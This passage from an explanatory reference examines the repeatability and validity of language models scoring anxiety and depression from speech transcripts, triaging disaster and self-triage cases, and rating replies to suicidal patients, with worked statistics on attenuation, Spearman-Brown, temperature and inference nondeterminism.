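The HADS study also tested whether any run gave generally higher or lower scores than the others. For Llama on the worst transcript, the p-values were 0.04 for anxiety and 0.03 for depression, and the researchers concluded that the runs differed systematically. This is hard to accept because all three runs used the same model, prompt and text. The study made 24 of these comparisons, and at the usual 5% threshold about one would be significant by chance. The two significant results are also not independent, because each answer contained both scores.

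### The match with HADS

The table gives the Spearman correlations between the models' scores and HADS. These compare how the two measures rank the speakers and ignore how far apart the speakers' scores are. Each model's score is the average of its three runs.

| Model and scale | Human transcript | Whisper Large | Whisper Medium | Whisper Small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4, anxiety | 0.469 | 0.430 | 0.496 | 0.503 |
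| Gemma-2-9B, anxiety | 0.476 | 0.451 | 0.443 | 0.409 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, anxiety | 0.451 | 0.429 | 0.346 | 0.338 |
| Phi-4, depression | 0.564 | 0.496 | 0.496 | 0.511 |
| Gemma-2-9B, depression | 0.476 | 0.449 | 0.398 | 0.379 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, depression | 0.475 | 0.484 | 0.451 | 0.422 |

Gemma was the most repeatable model, with an ICC above 0.94 throughout, but its correlation with HADS was never higher than 0.476. Phi-4's depression scores matched HADS better than Gemma's on all four transcripts, and even Llama's did so on the three automatic ones.

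Gemma's depression scores also lost more validity than the other models' as the transcripts got worse. Their correlation with HADS fell by 0.10 between the human transcript and the small Whisper model's, compared with 0.05 for both Phi-4 and Llama. Gemma's ICC hardly changed, so a clinic that monitored only the agreement between runs would have missed this loss. Loweimi and colleagues describe the validity of the two repeatable models as largely preserved, which is fair for Phi-4 but generous for Gemma, which lost a fifth of its correlation. They also describe depression scores as generally more resilient than anxiety scores, but that was true only of Llama.

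All of these correlations are moderate. At the highest, 0.564, the model's ranking accounts for about a third of the variation in the questionnaire's ranking. This is reasonable for a minute of speech about lockdown, and two psychologists reading the same transcripts might not do much better, but it is too weak to place an individual in a HADS band.

In the companion study, Loweimi and colleagues report a much higher correlation of 0.8 for the best model on 75% of the speakers. They interpret it as a sign of what models can do when a recording contains enough information. However, they selected the speakers whose model scores were closest to their questionnaire scores, not those who had said the most. This would raise any correlation. Two unrelated sets of normally distributed scores with the same mean and spread would correlate at about 0.46 after the same selection. A clinic could not select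 speakers this way, because it would need the questionnaire scores that the model is supposed to replace. On all 111 speakers, the best model's rank correlation was 0.408.

### Phi-4 and the missing hesitations

Phi-4's anxiety scores seemed to improve with the worst transcript, with the correlation rising from 0.469 to 0.503. Loweimi and colleagues attribute this to hesitation words. Phi-4 cited "erm" more often than any other word as evidence of anxiety. The researchers argue that hesitation in older speakers is a sign of arousal, not anxiety, so Phi-4 was overestimating anxiety in people who hesitated a lot. Whisper removed a source of error by deleting many of the hesitations.

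If this is right, the hesitations are a good example of construct-irrelevant variance, and the prompt partly caused it. Every model's prompt included an instruction to identify hesitation markers, with "erm" as an example, and Phi-4 may simply have followed it.

The evidence for this is thin, though. Phi-4's correlation fell to 0.430 with the large Whisper, which deleted almost as many words as the small one. "Erm" was also prominent in the other two models' lists, but their anxiety scores became less valid on every automatic transcript. The gain of 0.034 could easily be due to chance, because it is smaller than its standard error, which is about 0.05 in a sample of this size. Deleting only the hesitations from the human transcripts and scoring them again would test the explanation directly, by separating the effect of hesitations from that of Whisper's other mistakes.

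This case also shows why transcription is an awkward test of robustness. A robust score should not change when Whisper misspells the name of a street. It is less clear that the score should stay the same when Whisper removes every "erm", because hesitations are part of how the person spoke and the model was prompted to consider them.

### How random error weakens a correlation

The correlations in the table are for scores averaged over three runs, while the ICCs are for single runs. Together, two formulas from classical test theory convert these figures into the validity a clinic should expect from one run.

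The first is the attenuation formula, which Charles Spearman published in 1904. A correlation is the covariance of two sets of scores, a measure of how far they rise and fall together, divided by the product of their standard deviations. Suppose that each set consists of true scores plus random errors, and that the errors have nothing to do with each other or with the true scores. On average, the errors then add nothing to the covariance, because they are as likely to push the two scores in opposite directions as in the same one. But they do increase both standard deviations. Reliability is the true variance divided by the observed variance, so an observed standard deviation equals the true one divided by the square root of the reliability. Substituting this for both measures gives:

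observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

*A standard for test reliability in group research* gives the formula for the correlation expected between two imperfectly reliable measures. If a model has a reliability of 0.64, the questionnaire has a reliability of 0.81 and their true scores correlate at 0.70, the observed correlation will be about 0.70 × √(0.64 × 0.81), or 0.50. *A measure of reliability convergence to select and optimize cognitive tasks* describes an experiment that found the same effect in real data, using progressively smaller portions of people's results on pairs of mental tests. As the reliability fell, so did the average correlation between the tests.

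The formula can also show how much of a model's shortfall comes from random error in the questionnaire. *Treating to target in multiple sclerosis*, a review of outcome measures, gives an average reliability of 0.82 for the HADS depression questions, based on how well the answers agree with one another. *Benevolence*, a study of stress and self-compassion at work, cites a lower figure of 0.71 from people who took the questionnaire twice, some of whose moods had presumably changed in between. Correcting Phi-4's best correlation, 0.564, for random error in both the model and the questionnaire raises it only to between 0.63 and 0.68. Most of the mismatch therefore remains after this correction. Either the recordings do not contain enough information about depression, or the model does not use it well.

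The correction assumes the errors are unrelated. *Corruption of the Pearson correlation coefficient by measurement error* shows that other kinds of error can make an observed correlation too high instead of too low. That could happen here if people who play down their distress on a questionnaire also play it down when they talk about their day. The model's scores and the questionnaire scores would then agree partly because both were too low for the same people.

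### The reliability of an average

The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of several measurements. Spearman and William Brown published it independently in 1910, for tests made longer by adding questions, but it works equally well for repeated runs. Let T be the variance of the true scores and E the error variance of one run. Averaging k runs leaves T unchanged and divides E by k, provided that the errors are independent. The reliability of the average is then T ÷ (T + E/k). Writing r for the reliability of one run, T ÷ (T + E), turns this into:

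reliability of the average of k runs = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Assuming that errors are independent is much safer for a language model than for people. Each run of the model is a random draw with no record of the previous run, whereas people remember their earlier answers, which often makes the assumption doubtful.

Llama's depression scores on the worst transcript had a single-run reliability of 0.381. Averaging three runs would raise this from poor to moderate, since the Spearman-Brown formula gives 3 × 0.381 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.381), or 0.65. Gemma's reliability would rise only from 0.953 to 0.98, because its scores had very little random error to remove.

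### The validity of a single run

On the worst transcript, Llama's average depression score correlated with HADS at 0.422 and Gemma's at 0.379. A clinic might choose Llama based on these figures. The following calculation, made for this reference and not taken from the paper, estimates what the correlations would have been if each model had scored every speaker only once.

By the attenuation formula, the correlation for one run and the correlation for an average contain the same true correlation and the same questionnaire reliability. Dividing one by the other removes both, which leaves:

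correlation for one run = correlation for the average × √(reliability of one run ÷ reliability of the average)

For Llama, this is 0.422 × √(0.381 ÷ 0.649), or 0.32. For Gemma, it is 0.379 × √(0.953 ÷ 0.984), or 0.37. Gemma now ranks above Llama, reversing their original order. The table also shows the same calculation for anxiety, where Gemma was already ahead and its lead grows.

| Whisper Small transcript | Reliability, one run | Reliability, average of three | Correlation with HADS, average of three | Expected correlation, one run |
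|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, depression | 0.381 | 0.65 | 0.422 | 0.32 |
| Gemma-2-9B, depression | 0.953 | 0.98 | 0.379 | 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, anxiety | 0.358 | 0.63 | 0.338 | 0.26 |
| Gemma-2-9B, anxiety | 0.955 | 0.98 | 0.409 | 0.40 |

The reversal shows how averaging can affect a comparison, but it does not establish that Gemma is the better model. With 111 people, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.26 to 0.56 for a correlation of 0.42, and from about 0.21 to 0.53 for a correlation of 0.38. The gap of 0.043 between the models has a standard error of about 0.07, even after accounting for both models having scored the same speakers. It is therefore unclear from this study which model has the higher validity, either for one run or for three.

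Both formulas also assume Pearson correlations, which use the scores themselves, whereas Loweimi and colleagues used ranks. This probably matters little for typical scores. In the companion study, the Pearson and Spearman correlations for these three models differed by less than 0.02. It could matter more if a few extreme scores caused Llama's low ICC, because such scores affect an ICC much more than they affect a ranking. In that case, the expected value of 0.32 is too low.

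Reporting the average of three runs was reasonable, since Loweimi and colleagues recommend that clinics do the same. For a clinic that does, the relevant correlations are 0.422 for Llama and 0.379 for Gemma. With only two runs, Llama's expected correlation would be 0.39, still slightly above Gemma's. But running a model once is simpler and takes less computation, and a reader who sees only the published correlations would not know that Llama's depends on the extra runs.

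The study tested robustness directly by comparing each speaker's score from the human transcript with the score from an automatic one. Gemma's depression scores from the human and the worst automatic transcripts correlated at 0.871, and Llama's at only 0.596. The researchers attribute Llama's low correlation to transcription errors, but its scores would have differed somewhat even if it had read the same transcript twice. By the same formulas, this random error alone would have limited Llama's correlation to about 0.78. Correcting for random error raises the correlations to about 0.77 for Llama and 0.89 for Gemma. Llama still looks more sensitive to transcription errors, but the gap between the models is less than half as large.

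### What averaging cannot remove

Averaging scores over repeated runs reduces random error, but with diminishing returns. On the worst transcript, Llama would need about 15 runs per speaker for its depression scores to reach a reliability of 0.90. Averaging does not reduce errors that are the same in every run.

Running the language model again would not reveal transcription errors, because every run read the same faulty text. If Whisper dropped the word "not" from a sentence, it was missing in all three runs. Transcribing the recording again with a different program might reveal such an error.

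Loweimi and colleagues used only one prompt, which told the model to look for hesitations, so their ICCs cannot show how much the prompt's wording affected the scores.

Correlations also do not reveal a constant bias. Loweimi and colleagues list a statistical test for whether the models' HADS scores were generally too high or too low, but they do not report its results. The companion study used a well-being scale that runs from 18 to 126. The speakers averaged 91.7, and all 12 models gave lower averages. Phi-4's was 71.4, Gemma's 67.0 and Llama's 60.2, which is almost two standard deviations too low. Phi-4 also compressed the differences between people, with a standard deviation of 9.4 instead of the true 16.8. A clinic that used the questionnaire's cut-offs would have classified many contented people as having only moderate well-being. These results show that models can misjudge the level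 of a whole group while ranking its members moderately well, but they do not show that the same models overestimate depression, because they come from a different scale.

Well-being scores that are too low would presumably lead to false alarms, and depression scores that are too low would lead to missed cases. If a bias is constant, a clinic can correct it by collecting questionnaire scores from a new sample of its own patients, comparing them with the model's scores, and moving the cut-off. The clinic must repeat this whenever the model or the prompt changes.

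### Agreement on scores without agreement on evidence

The models had to name the words that influenced their scores, so Loweimi and colleagues could check this evidence as well as the scores. They first looked for each cited word in the transcript, allowing for small spelling differences. With human transcripts, they found 93% to 95% of the words cited by Phi-4 and Gemma, compared with 77% of Llama's for anxiety and 81% for depression. Llama often gave clinical labels such as "social withdrawal" instead of the speaker's own words. Such a label may be a reasonable summary, but a clinician cannot check it by searching the text.

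The researchers then measured the overlap between word lists by dividing the number of shared words by the number of distinct words across both lists. If two models cite five words each and have two in common, the overlap is 2 ÷ 8, or 0.25. The average overlap between models was 0.22 to 0.25 for anxiety and 0.07 to 0.17 for depression. Yet the same models' scores correlated at up to 0.87, so the scores largely agreed on which speakers were more anxious or depressed even though the cited words were mostly different.

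Even a single model did not always cite the same evidence from run to run. For depression, the overlap between runs was 0.62 for Gemma, 0.38 for Phi-4 and 0.21 for Llama. The models rank in the same order by ICC, so those with steadier scores also had steadier evidence. With only three models, this may be a coincidence.

Loweimi and colleagues subtract the overlap from the correlation and report a gap of 0.5 to 0.7. This difference has little meaning because an overlap of 0.25 is not the same degree of agreement as a correlation of 0.25. The overlap also counts "worry" and "worried" as a complete mismatch if the lists contain exact words. Scores based on different evidence can still be correct, just as two psychiatrists could notice different remarks by the same patient and correctly reach the same conclusion.

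A clinician who sees a depression score next to five highlighted words will probably assume those words explain it, although another run or model might have highlighted different ones. Loweimi and colleagues advise clinicians to rely only on words that several runs or models cite. But such agreement would not prove that the words influenced the score. All three models cited "erm", for example, perhaps because the prompt mentioned it. To find out whether a word affects the score, researchers would have to remove it and see whether the score changes.

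Agreement between the models' scores is also limited evidence that the scores are valid. On the human transcripts, Phi-4's and Gemma's anxiety scores correlated at 0.87 with each other, but at only 0.47 and 0.48 with HADS. If the two models' scores were related only through the anxiety that HADS measures, they would correlate at about 0.47 × 0.48, or 0.22. Allowing for random error in the questionnaire raises this to about 0.27. Most of the agreement must therefore come from something else that affects both models' scores, such as hesitations, a gloomy account of lockdown or the wording of the shared prompt. Some of it could be real distress that the questionnaire misses. But a clinic that used Gemma to check Phi-4's scores would usually get the same answer, including for many of the speakers whom Phi-4 had scored wrongly.

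## Triage with repeated runs: steadier answers that were not more correct

Triage means sorting patients by how urgently they need care. It suits repeated testing because the answer is usually one of a few categories, so a disagreement between two runs is easy to see. Franc, Hertelendy and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy of a Commercial Large Language Model (ChatGPT) to Perform Disaster Triage*, collected 35,190 triage answers from GPT-4 in September 2023. That version is long obsolete and its scores are of historical interest, but the study's method still matters. It comes from factory quality control and separates the effect of rerunning a prompt from the effect of rewording it.

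### Nine prompts and 391 casualties

The model had to apply START (Simple Triage and Rapid Treatment), a flowchart for rescuers at a disaster. Casualties who can walk are green. Those who do not breathe even after a rescuer opens the airway are black, meaning dead or beyond help. Those who breathe fast, have poor circulation or cannot follow simple commands are red, for immediate treatment. Everyone else is yellow.

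Franc and colleagues used 391 vignettes, most of them from a training database for disaster medicine. Two specialists independently assigned each vignette a triage colour. They agreed on 345 (a kappa of 0.81), and a third specialist decided the rest. The researchers wrote nine prompts without consulting one another, then ran each prompt ten times with every vignette in GPT-4. They left the temperature at its default and asked for only a colour.

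### How a gage study divides the variation

Engineers check a measuring gauge with a gage repeatability and reproducibility study, in which several workers each measure the same parts several times. If one worker gets different readings from the same part, the gauge is imprecise. Differences between workers show that they use the gauge differently. The remaining variation comes from real differences in the parts' sizes. Here GPT-4 is the gauge, the prompts are the workers and the vignettes are the parts.

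The researchers coded red as 1, yellow as 2, green as 3 and black as 4. For each of the 3,519 pairings of a prompt with a vignette, they calculated the range of the ten answers by subtracting the lowest from the highest. Nine yellows and one green, for example, give a range of 1. The average range was 0.63.

Ten readings from a normal distribution have an average range of about 3.08 standard deviations, so a range of 0.63 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.20. Franc and colleagues report 0.17 and do not give the divisor they used. They report 0.091 for the effect of the prompts. The square root of the sum of the squares of 0.17 and 0.091 is 0.19, the total measurement error in units of the triage scale.

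The last step expresses the squared figures as shares of the total variance. Rerunning the same prompt accounted for 14%, changing the prompt for about 4%, and differences between vignettes for 81%. Rounding presumably explains the missing 1%. The vignettes' share is in effect an intraclass correlation of about 0.81, which is good by Koo and Li's bands. But it covers every consistent difference between vignettes in GPT-4's answers, including consistent mistakes. If the model calls a yellow patient red in all 90 answers, the method counts that as a real difference between patients.

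Under the industrial guidelines that Franc and colleagues cite, a gauge is acceptable for general use if its error is below 10%, acceptable only for low-risk uses up to 30%, and unacceptable above that. In industrial practice, these limits usually apply to standard deviations. Repeatability and reproducibility together make up 18% of the variance for GPT-4, which corresponds to 42% of the standard deviation (the square root of 0.18 is 0.42), so GPT-4 would fail. It would fall in the middle band only if the limits were applied to variance.

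The 4% for prompts may also be too low. The usual industrial formula compares each worker's overall average (here, each prompt's), so two prompts that assign the same mix of colours count as equivalent even if they disagree about individual patients. Franc and colleagues describe a different calculation, based on the range of all the answers to one vignette. That range averaged 1.52, equivalent to a standard deviation of about 0.3, which is hard to reconcile with the published 0.091. They probably used the usual formula. If so, their conclusion that wording matters less than run-to-run noise is not well supported.

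Colour codes are also poorly suited to a method that subtracts numbers. A change from red to black counts as three times as large as a change from yellow to green, although red and black are neighbouring branches of the START flowchart.

### Repeatability and accuracy, prompt by prompt

All ten answers were the same in 49.3% of the pairings. One different answer is enough to break unanimity, so even a model with a 93% chance of giving its usual answer on each run would be unanimous over ten runs only about half the time. But in 9% of the pairings the answers were at least two categories apart, which is a serious disagreement about a casualty. Only 27 of the 391 vignettes got the same colour in every run of every prompt.

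GPT-4 matched the specialists in 63.9% of its valid answers. The table lists the prompts from the most to the least repeatable.

| Prompt | Average range over ten runs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.36 | 54.4% |
| 1 | 0.46 | 71.8% |
| 2 | 0.49 | 72.0% |
| 6 | 0.53 | 60.6% |
| 7 | 0.54 | 66.8% |
| 9 | 0.61 | 71.3% |
| 5 | 0.66 | 68.7% |
| 3 | 0.72 | 63.1% |
| 4 | 1.27 | 46.7% |

Prompt 8 was the most repeatable and the second least accurate. A hospital that chose its prompt by repeatability alone would have picked it and lost almost 18 percentage points of accuracy compared with prompt 2. Prompt 4 was the worst on both measures, and it accounts for most of the apparent link between them. The correlation between range and accuracy is −0.59 across all nine prompts, which suggests that steadier prompts are more accurate, but it becomes +0.30 without prompt 4. Neither figure means much with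 so few prompts, but repeatability was clearly a poor guide to which one to use.

Perfect repeatability is easy to get, since a program could answer "green" every time. That program would have been right in 51% of cases, because 201 of the vignettes were green. Its accuracy would have been higher than prompt 4's and within three points of prompt 8's, even though it would have left every red and yellow casualty waiting.

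The overall error rates similarly obscure how often GPT-4 under-triaged red patients. Its under-triage rate was 19.1% on the 35 red vignettes but only 3.1% overall, because most of the vignettes were green and a green patient can hardly be under-triaged. Its overall over-triage rate was 32.9%. Franc and colleagues cite a 2022 meta-analysis in which people using START were 73% accurate, with 14% over-triage and 10% under-triage. GPT-4's best prompt nearly matched that accuracy, although the cases were different.

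The published margins of error are too narrow. Franc and colleagues report a margin of 0.25 percentage points for overall accuracy, which would be right for 35,000 independent answers, but ninety answers about the same patient are far from independent. If GPT-4 had been either always right or always wrong about each vignette, the margin would be about 2.4 points. The correct margin is somewhere between these two figures.

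The paper also has some errors that don't affect the main result but could confuse a reader who consults only the abstract. It gives the best accuracy as 71.8%, but its table shows 72.0% for prompt 2. The effect of the prompts is 4.1% in the abstract and 4.2% in the results. The text gives the number of prompt-vignette pairings as 391 instead of 3,519, and uses "reproducibility" for the repeatability of prompts 4 and 8. It reports the total error as "0.19%", but the figure is 0.19 points on the triage scale. The conclusion puts "overall precision" below 50%, probably referring to the 49.3% of pairings that were unanimous.

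### Lowering the temperature

Much of GPT-4's run-to-run variation presumably came from random sampling, so a natural fix is to set the temperature to 0. *Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage* (Harada, 2026) tested this with GPT-4o-mini, a small, inexpensive OpenAI model. Harada combined invented Japanese people with invented symptoms to make 24 mild, 24 intermediate and 24 urgent cases. The model had to choose one of ten actions, from resting (A0) to calling an ambulance (A9). The options in between included self-care, seeing a pharmacist, calling a telephone hotline, making a routine clinic visit and going to the emergency department (A8).

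Harada measured stability by modal agreement, the share of a case's runs that gave the most common answer. If six runs in ten choose self-care and four choose a pharmacist, modal agreement is 0.6. Two prompts presented the same information, one as a short story and the other as a list of attributes.

| Urgent cases | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Modal agreement, story prompt | 0.44 | 0.91 |
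| Modal agreement, list prompt | 0.46 | 0.93 |
| Under-triage, story prompt | 100% | 100% |
| Under-triage, list prompt | 99.7% | 100% |

At the lower temperature, agreement doubled but safety did not improve. Harada described the model as "more stably wrong". The 99.7% corresponds to one adequate answer out of roughly 350, and at temperature 0 there were none. At that setting, the model usually chose self-care for a sudden severe headache that got worse with movement, a swollen face with throat discomfort, and bleeding that would not stop.

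This happens because lowering the temperature makes a model choose its most probable answer more often. Suppose a model gives the right category a probability of 30% and a wrong one 70%. At temperature 1 it is right in three runs out of ten, and at temperature 0 it is never right. If the probabilities are reversed, it is right in seven runs out of ten at temperature 1 and in every run at temperature 0. Lowering the temperature therefore improves accuracy for patients the model usually gets right and reduces it for those it usually gets wrong. Taking the majority answer over many runs has the same effect, much as averaging the depression scores did not remove their bias. GPT-4o-mini gave the adequate actions almost no probability, so no temperature setting could have corrected its answers for the urgent cases.

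### What the model was asked to do

Both of Harada's prompts told GPT-4o-mini to behave as a layperson, not a clinician, and to avoid giving diagnoses or treatment advice. The invented people had money worries, varying trust in medicine and different levels of anxiety. The ten actions included things ordinary people do, such as asking family and searching online. A model following these instructions might reasonably choose self-care for a bad headache, since many people with one take a painkiller and lie down. The study may therefore have measured how GPT-4o-mini imitates patients rather than how it would advise them. Harada reports the instruction in the methods but does not list it among the limitations, and discusses the answers throughout as recommendations to a user.

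Under-triage was almost total whatever the person's age, anxiety or knowledge of health, which counts somewhat against this reading. A good imitation would presumably have sent at least some of the anxious people to hospital, but the model may have been bad at imitation. Running the same cases with an instruction to advise the person would settle the question. Until someone does, the 100% should not be quoted as the failure rate of GPT-4o-mini as a triage adviser. There is a related dispute about how the test format affects the answers in tests of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health service for consumers.

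The reference answers are another weakness, because Harada drew them up from Japanese literature on emergency care and telephone triage, and no panel of clinicians reviewed them. This hardly matters for a swollen face and throat, which any emergency doctor would want to see, but it could matter for less obvious cases. The urgent cases also came from only six sets of symptoms, each paired with several people, so the 1,422 urgent answers cover a very narrow range of clinical problems.

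In the 48 mild and intermediate cases, every action from resting to a clinic visit counted as acceptable. A program that always answered "rest" would have scored the same as GPT-4o-mini did at temperature 0, with no serious errors in those cases and 100% under-triage in the urgent ones. Harada calls the model conservative in the milder cases because it made no serious errors there, but that program would qualify for the same reason.

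The finding about temperature holds despite these objections. Whether GPT-4o-mini was advising patients or imitating them, its answers became far more consistent but no closer to the reference.

### Why temperature 0 still leaves some variation

Even at temperature 0, between 7% and 9% of GPT-4o-mini's answers in the urgent cases differed from its usual answer. The model does not sample randomly at that setting, so the variation must come from elsewhere. Suzuki's tests of glucose-meter paperwork showed that it arises mainly because servers process requests in batches and the batch affects rounding.

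Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. With three digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. But adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. A language model adds up thousands of numbers for every word. According to *LLM-42* (2026), a paper on making these systems deterministic, how the chips split up the sums depends on the size of the batch. The small rounding differences then pass from layer to layer and from word to word until one of them changes the output.

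*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 technical article from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, shows that a model's numbers vary with how many other people are using the service at that moment, which no individual user can see or control. If a server receives exactly the same batch twice, it produces exactly the same numbers. Many engineers had blamed the unpredictable order in which the parts of a chip finish their work, which the article finds is mostly not the cause. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that fixing the random seed (the number that starts the software's random draws) makes the sampling repeatable but has no effect on rounding.

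Thinking Machines Lab gave a large open model, Qwen3-235B, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". After the lab rewrote the software so that the order in which it added numbers no longer depended on the batch of requests processed together, all 1,000 texts were the same.

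Rounding can change a word only when two candidates are almost tied. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, measured how close the tie must be for a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. They compared the model's preferred token at 32,640 points in a text when it ran alone and when it ran in a batch of 32. The preferred token changed at 62 points, or 0.19%, and at each of these the two leading candidates were split about 51% to 49% or closer. No preferred token changed between two runs of the model alone.

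A rate of 0.19% per token is negligible for a one-word triage category, but if it applied independently at each step, a text of 1,000 tokens would have an 85% chance of at least one change. This particularly affects reasoning models, which write at length before they answer. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four models at temperature 0 on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. On a small set of competition mathematics problems, the accuracy of one reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the 12 set-ups. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which does not reason at length, it was 1.7 points. In triage, near-ties will tend to occur with borderline patients, whose category is already the hardest to choose.

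Harada's model wrote only a short structured answer, so a 7% to 9% deviation rate is higher than expected from these token-level figures. Harada did not look into the cause, but GPT-4o-mini may have had many near-ties in these cases, or OpenAI may have spread the requests over different hardware.

A hospital that runs its own model can remove this variation. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic mode for SGLang, a widely used program for running language models. Deterministic inference is slower. In Thinking Machines Lab's own test, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42 with the improved version of its fix. Storing numbers with more digits also works. Yuan and colleagues found almost no variation in accuracy with 32-bit numbers, which take twice the memory of the usual 16-bit ones.

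Users of commercial models have fewer options. In its 2025 technical documentation, Anthropic warned that even at temperature 0 "the results will not be fully deterministic". Newer models often do not accept the setting. The release notes in Anthropic's *Claude Platform* state that Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 return an error if a user changes the temperature. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the setting whenever the model reasons before answering, and GPT-6 Astra always reasons first. To measure how much the answers of such models vary, researchers have to ask the same question repeatedly.

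### Respiratory questions in July 2026

Xiao, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, put 150 questions about breathing problems to ChatGPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.1. They used the models' public websites, where users cannot set the temperature, and asked the questions once in early July 2026 and again about ten days later. A third of the questions described emergencies.

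The design avoids both main problems in Harada's study. The prompt specified that each model was responding directly to a patient, and a panel of five clinicians set the reference answers before the test. Two respiratory physicians then graded the answers without knowing which model had written them. They counted a pair of answers as consistent if both would lead the patient to do the same thing, even if the wording differed.

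| | ChatGPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Grok 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent pairs of answers | 94.0% | 89.3% | 84.7% |
| Exact match with the reference triage level | 77.3% | 70.7% | 63.3% |
| Exact or acceptable match | 88.7% | 82.0% | 75.3% |
| Clinically acceptable answer overall | 88.0% | 81.3% | 74.0% |

All the rows except the first come from the first round of answers. Each model was more consistent than it was correct. However, the gap of almost 17 points between ChatGPT-5.5's consistency and its exact matches exaggerates the difference, because the physicians judged consistency by its practical effect and exact matches on a strict five-level scale. The panel accepted more than one level for some questions, and counting any accepted level as correct shrinks the gap to about five points for ChatGPT-5.5, seven for Gemini and nine for Grok.

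These three models ranked in the same order for consistency and accuracy, unlike GPT-4's prompts. With only three models, this could easily be a coincidence, but it would also be expected if a better model more often gives the right answer consistently. If so, consistency may roughly indicate which model is better while still overstating how good each one is.

The models did worst on emergencies. Xiao and colleagues report that ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 8% of them, Gemini 16% and Grok 22%. These figures are probably too low, because the published counts do not add up. ChatGPT-5.5 gave an exact or acceptable recommendation in 42 of the 50 emergencies and under-triaged 4, which leaves 4 unexplained. Those 4 cannot be over-triage, since emergency is already the highest level, and the model failed to give a recommendation only twice in the whole study. If the count of 42 is right, ChatGPT-5.5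 under-triaged at least 6 of the 50, or 12%. The same reasoning gives at least 22% for Gemini and 26% for Grok.

Xiao and colleagues warn that a consistent pair may consist of two bad answers, and they do not report how often this happened. Their other figures allow an estimate. ChatGPT-5.5 gave 132 acceptable answers in the first round and 130 in the second, so chance alone would produce agreement on 77.9% of the questions. The published kappa of 0.78 then implies actual agreement on about 95%, or roughly 143 questions. (The exact number must be even, because the two totals differ by two. The counts therefore allow a kappa of 0.76 or 0.82 but not 0.78, and the other two models' kappas have the same problem, so the estimates below are ranges.)

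| | ChatGPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Grok 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable answers in the first round | 18 | 28 | 39 |
| Of these, unacceptable again in the second round | 15 or 16 | 21 or 22 | 28 or 29 |

The models repeated most of their bad answers when asked the same question again. Asking again would have replaced a bad answer with an acceptable one in about a quarter of cases for Grok, the least consistent model, but in only two or three of the 18 cases for ChatGPT-5.5. A patient who repeats a question to check the advice would therefore learn least from ChatGPT-5.5, the most consistent of the three models.

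## Psychiatric rating scales: stable, well correlated and still at the wrong level

A model can repeat its scores exactly, put patients in the right order and still score all of them too high. Suppose five patients score 3, 5, 9, 9 and 14 on the PHQ-9, and a model scores each of them 3 points higher in every run, at 6, 8, 12, 12 and 17. Correlation and repeatability are both perfect, but the two patients who scored 9 are now above the cut-off of 10.

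### Consistency, absolute agreement and limits of agreement

The two main forms of the ICC treat those 3 extra points differently. The consistency form ignores a constant difference between raters, and the absolute-agreement form counts it as error:

consistency = patient variance ÷ (patient variance + error variance)

absolute agreement = patient variance ÷ (patient variance + rater variance + error variance)

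In the example, the questionnaire and the model are the two raters. The patient variance is 18. The error variance is zero, because the two raters differ by 3 points on every patient. The raters' averages are 8 and 11, which have a variance of 4.5. Consistency is therefore 18 ÷ 18, or 1, and absolute agreement is 18 ÷ (18 + 4.5), or 0.80.

An intraclass correlation of 0.80 would count as good on Koo and Li's bands, although two patients in five are on the wrong side of the cut-off. In a more varied group, with a patient variance of 45, the same 3-point shift would give 0.91, which counts as excellent. The absolute-agreement form penalises a shift in level, but less heavily when patients differ more from one another.

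Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues (2025), in *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?*, computed both consistency and absolute agreement for four models that graded chatbots' replies to people seeking mental health support. GPT-4o's empathy grades had a consistency of 0.835 with those of human experts but an absolute agreement of only 0.288. On a five-point scale, its grades averaged 0.82 points higher than the experts'. This difference greatly reduced the agreement because the experts' average empathy grades for the nine chatbots ranged only from 3.62 to 4.60.

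Limits of agreement, a method popularised by the statisticians Martin Bland and Douglas Altman in the 1980s, avoid this dependence on the group. The analyst subtracts one score from the other for each patient, then takes the average difference plus and minus 1.96 standard deviations of the differences. If the differences are roughly normally distributed, about 95% of them fall between the two limits. If a model scores 3 points too high on average and the differences have a standard deviation of 2, the limits are −0.9 and 6.9. A clinician can see from these limits that a model score of 14 could belong to someone whose questionnaire score is 7 or 15. Bland and Altman also plotted each difference against the average of the two scores, which shows whether the model's error changes along the scale.

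### Ratings of replies to suicidal people

McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2025), in *Competency of Large Language Models in Evaluating Appropriate Responses to Suicidal Ideation*, used SIRI-2, a training test for mental health workers. It contains 24 remarks by an imagined suicidal patient, each followed by two possible replies from a clinician. The test-taker rates each of the 48 replies from −3 (highly inappropriate) to +3 (highly appropriate), and the criterion is the average rating of a panel of suicide experts. In June and July 2024, three researchers with separate accounts gave the test to three models, all of which have since been replaced.

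| | ChatGPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the experts | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.81 |
| Correlation between runs | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.73 |
| Replies rated higher than the experts rated them | 83% | 81% | 75% |
| Average difference from the experts | +0.87 | +0.61 | +0.73 |
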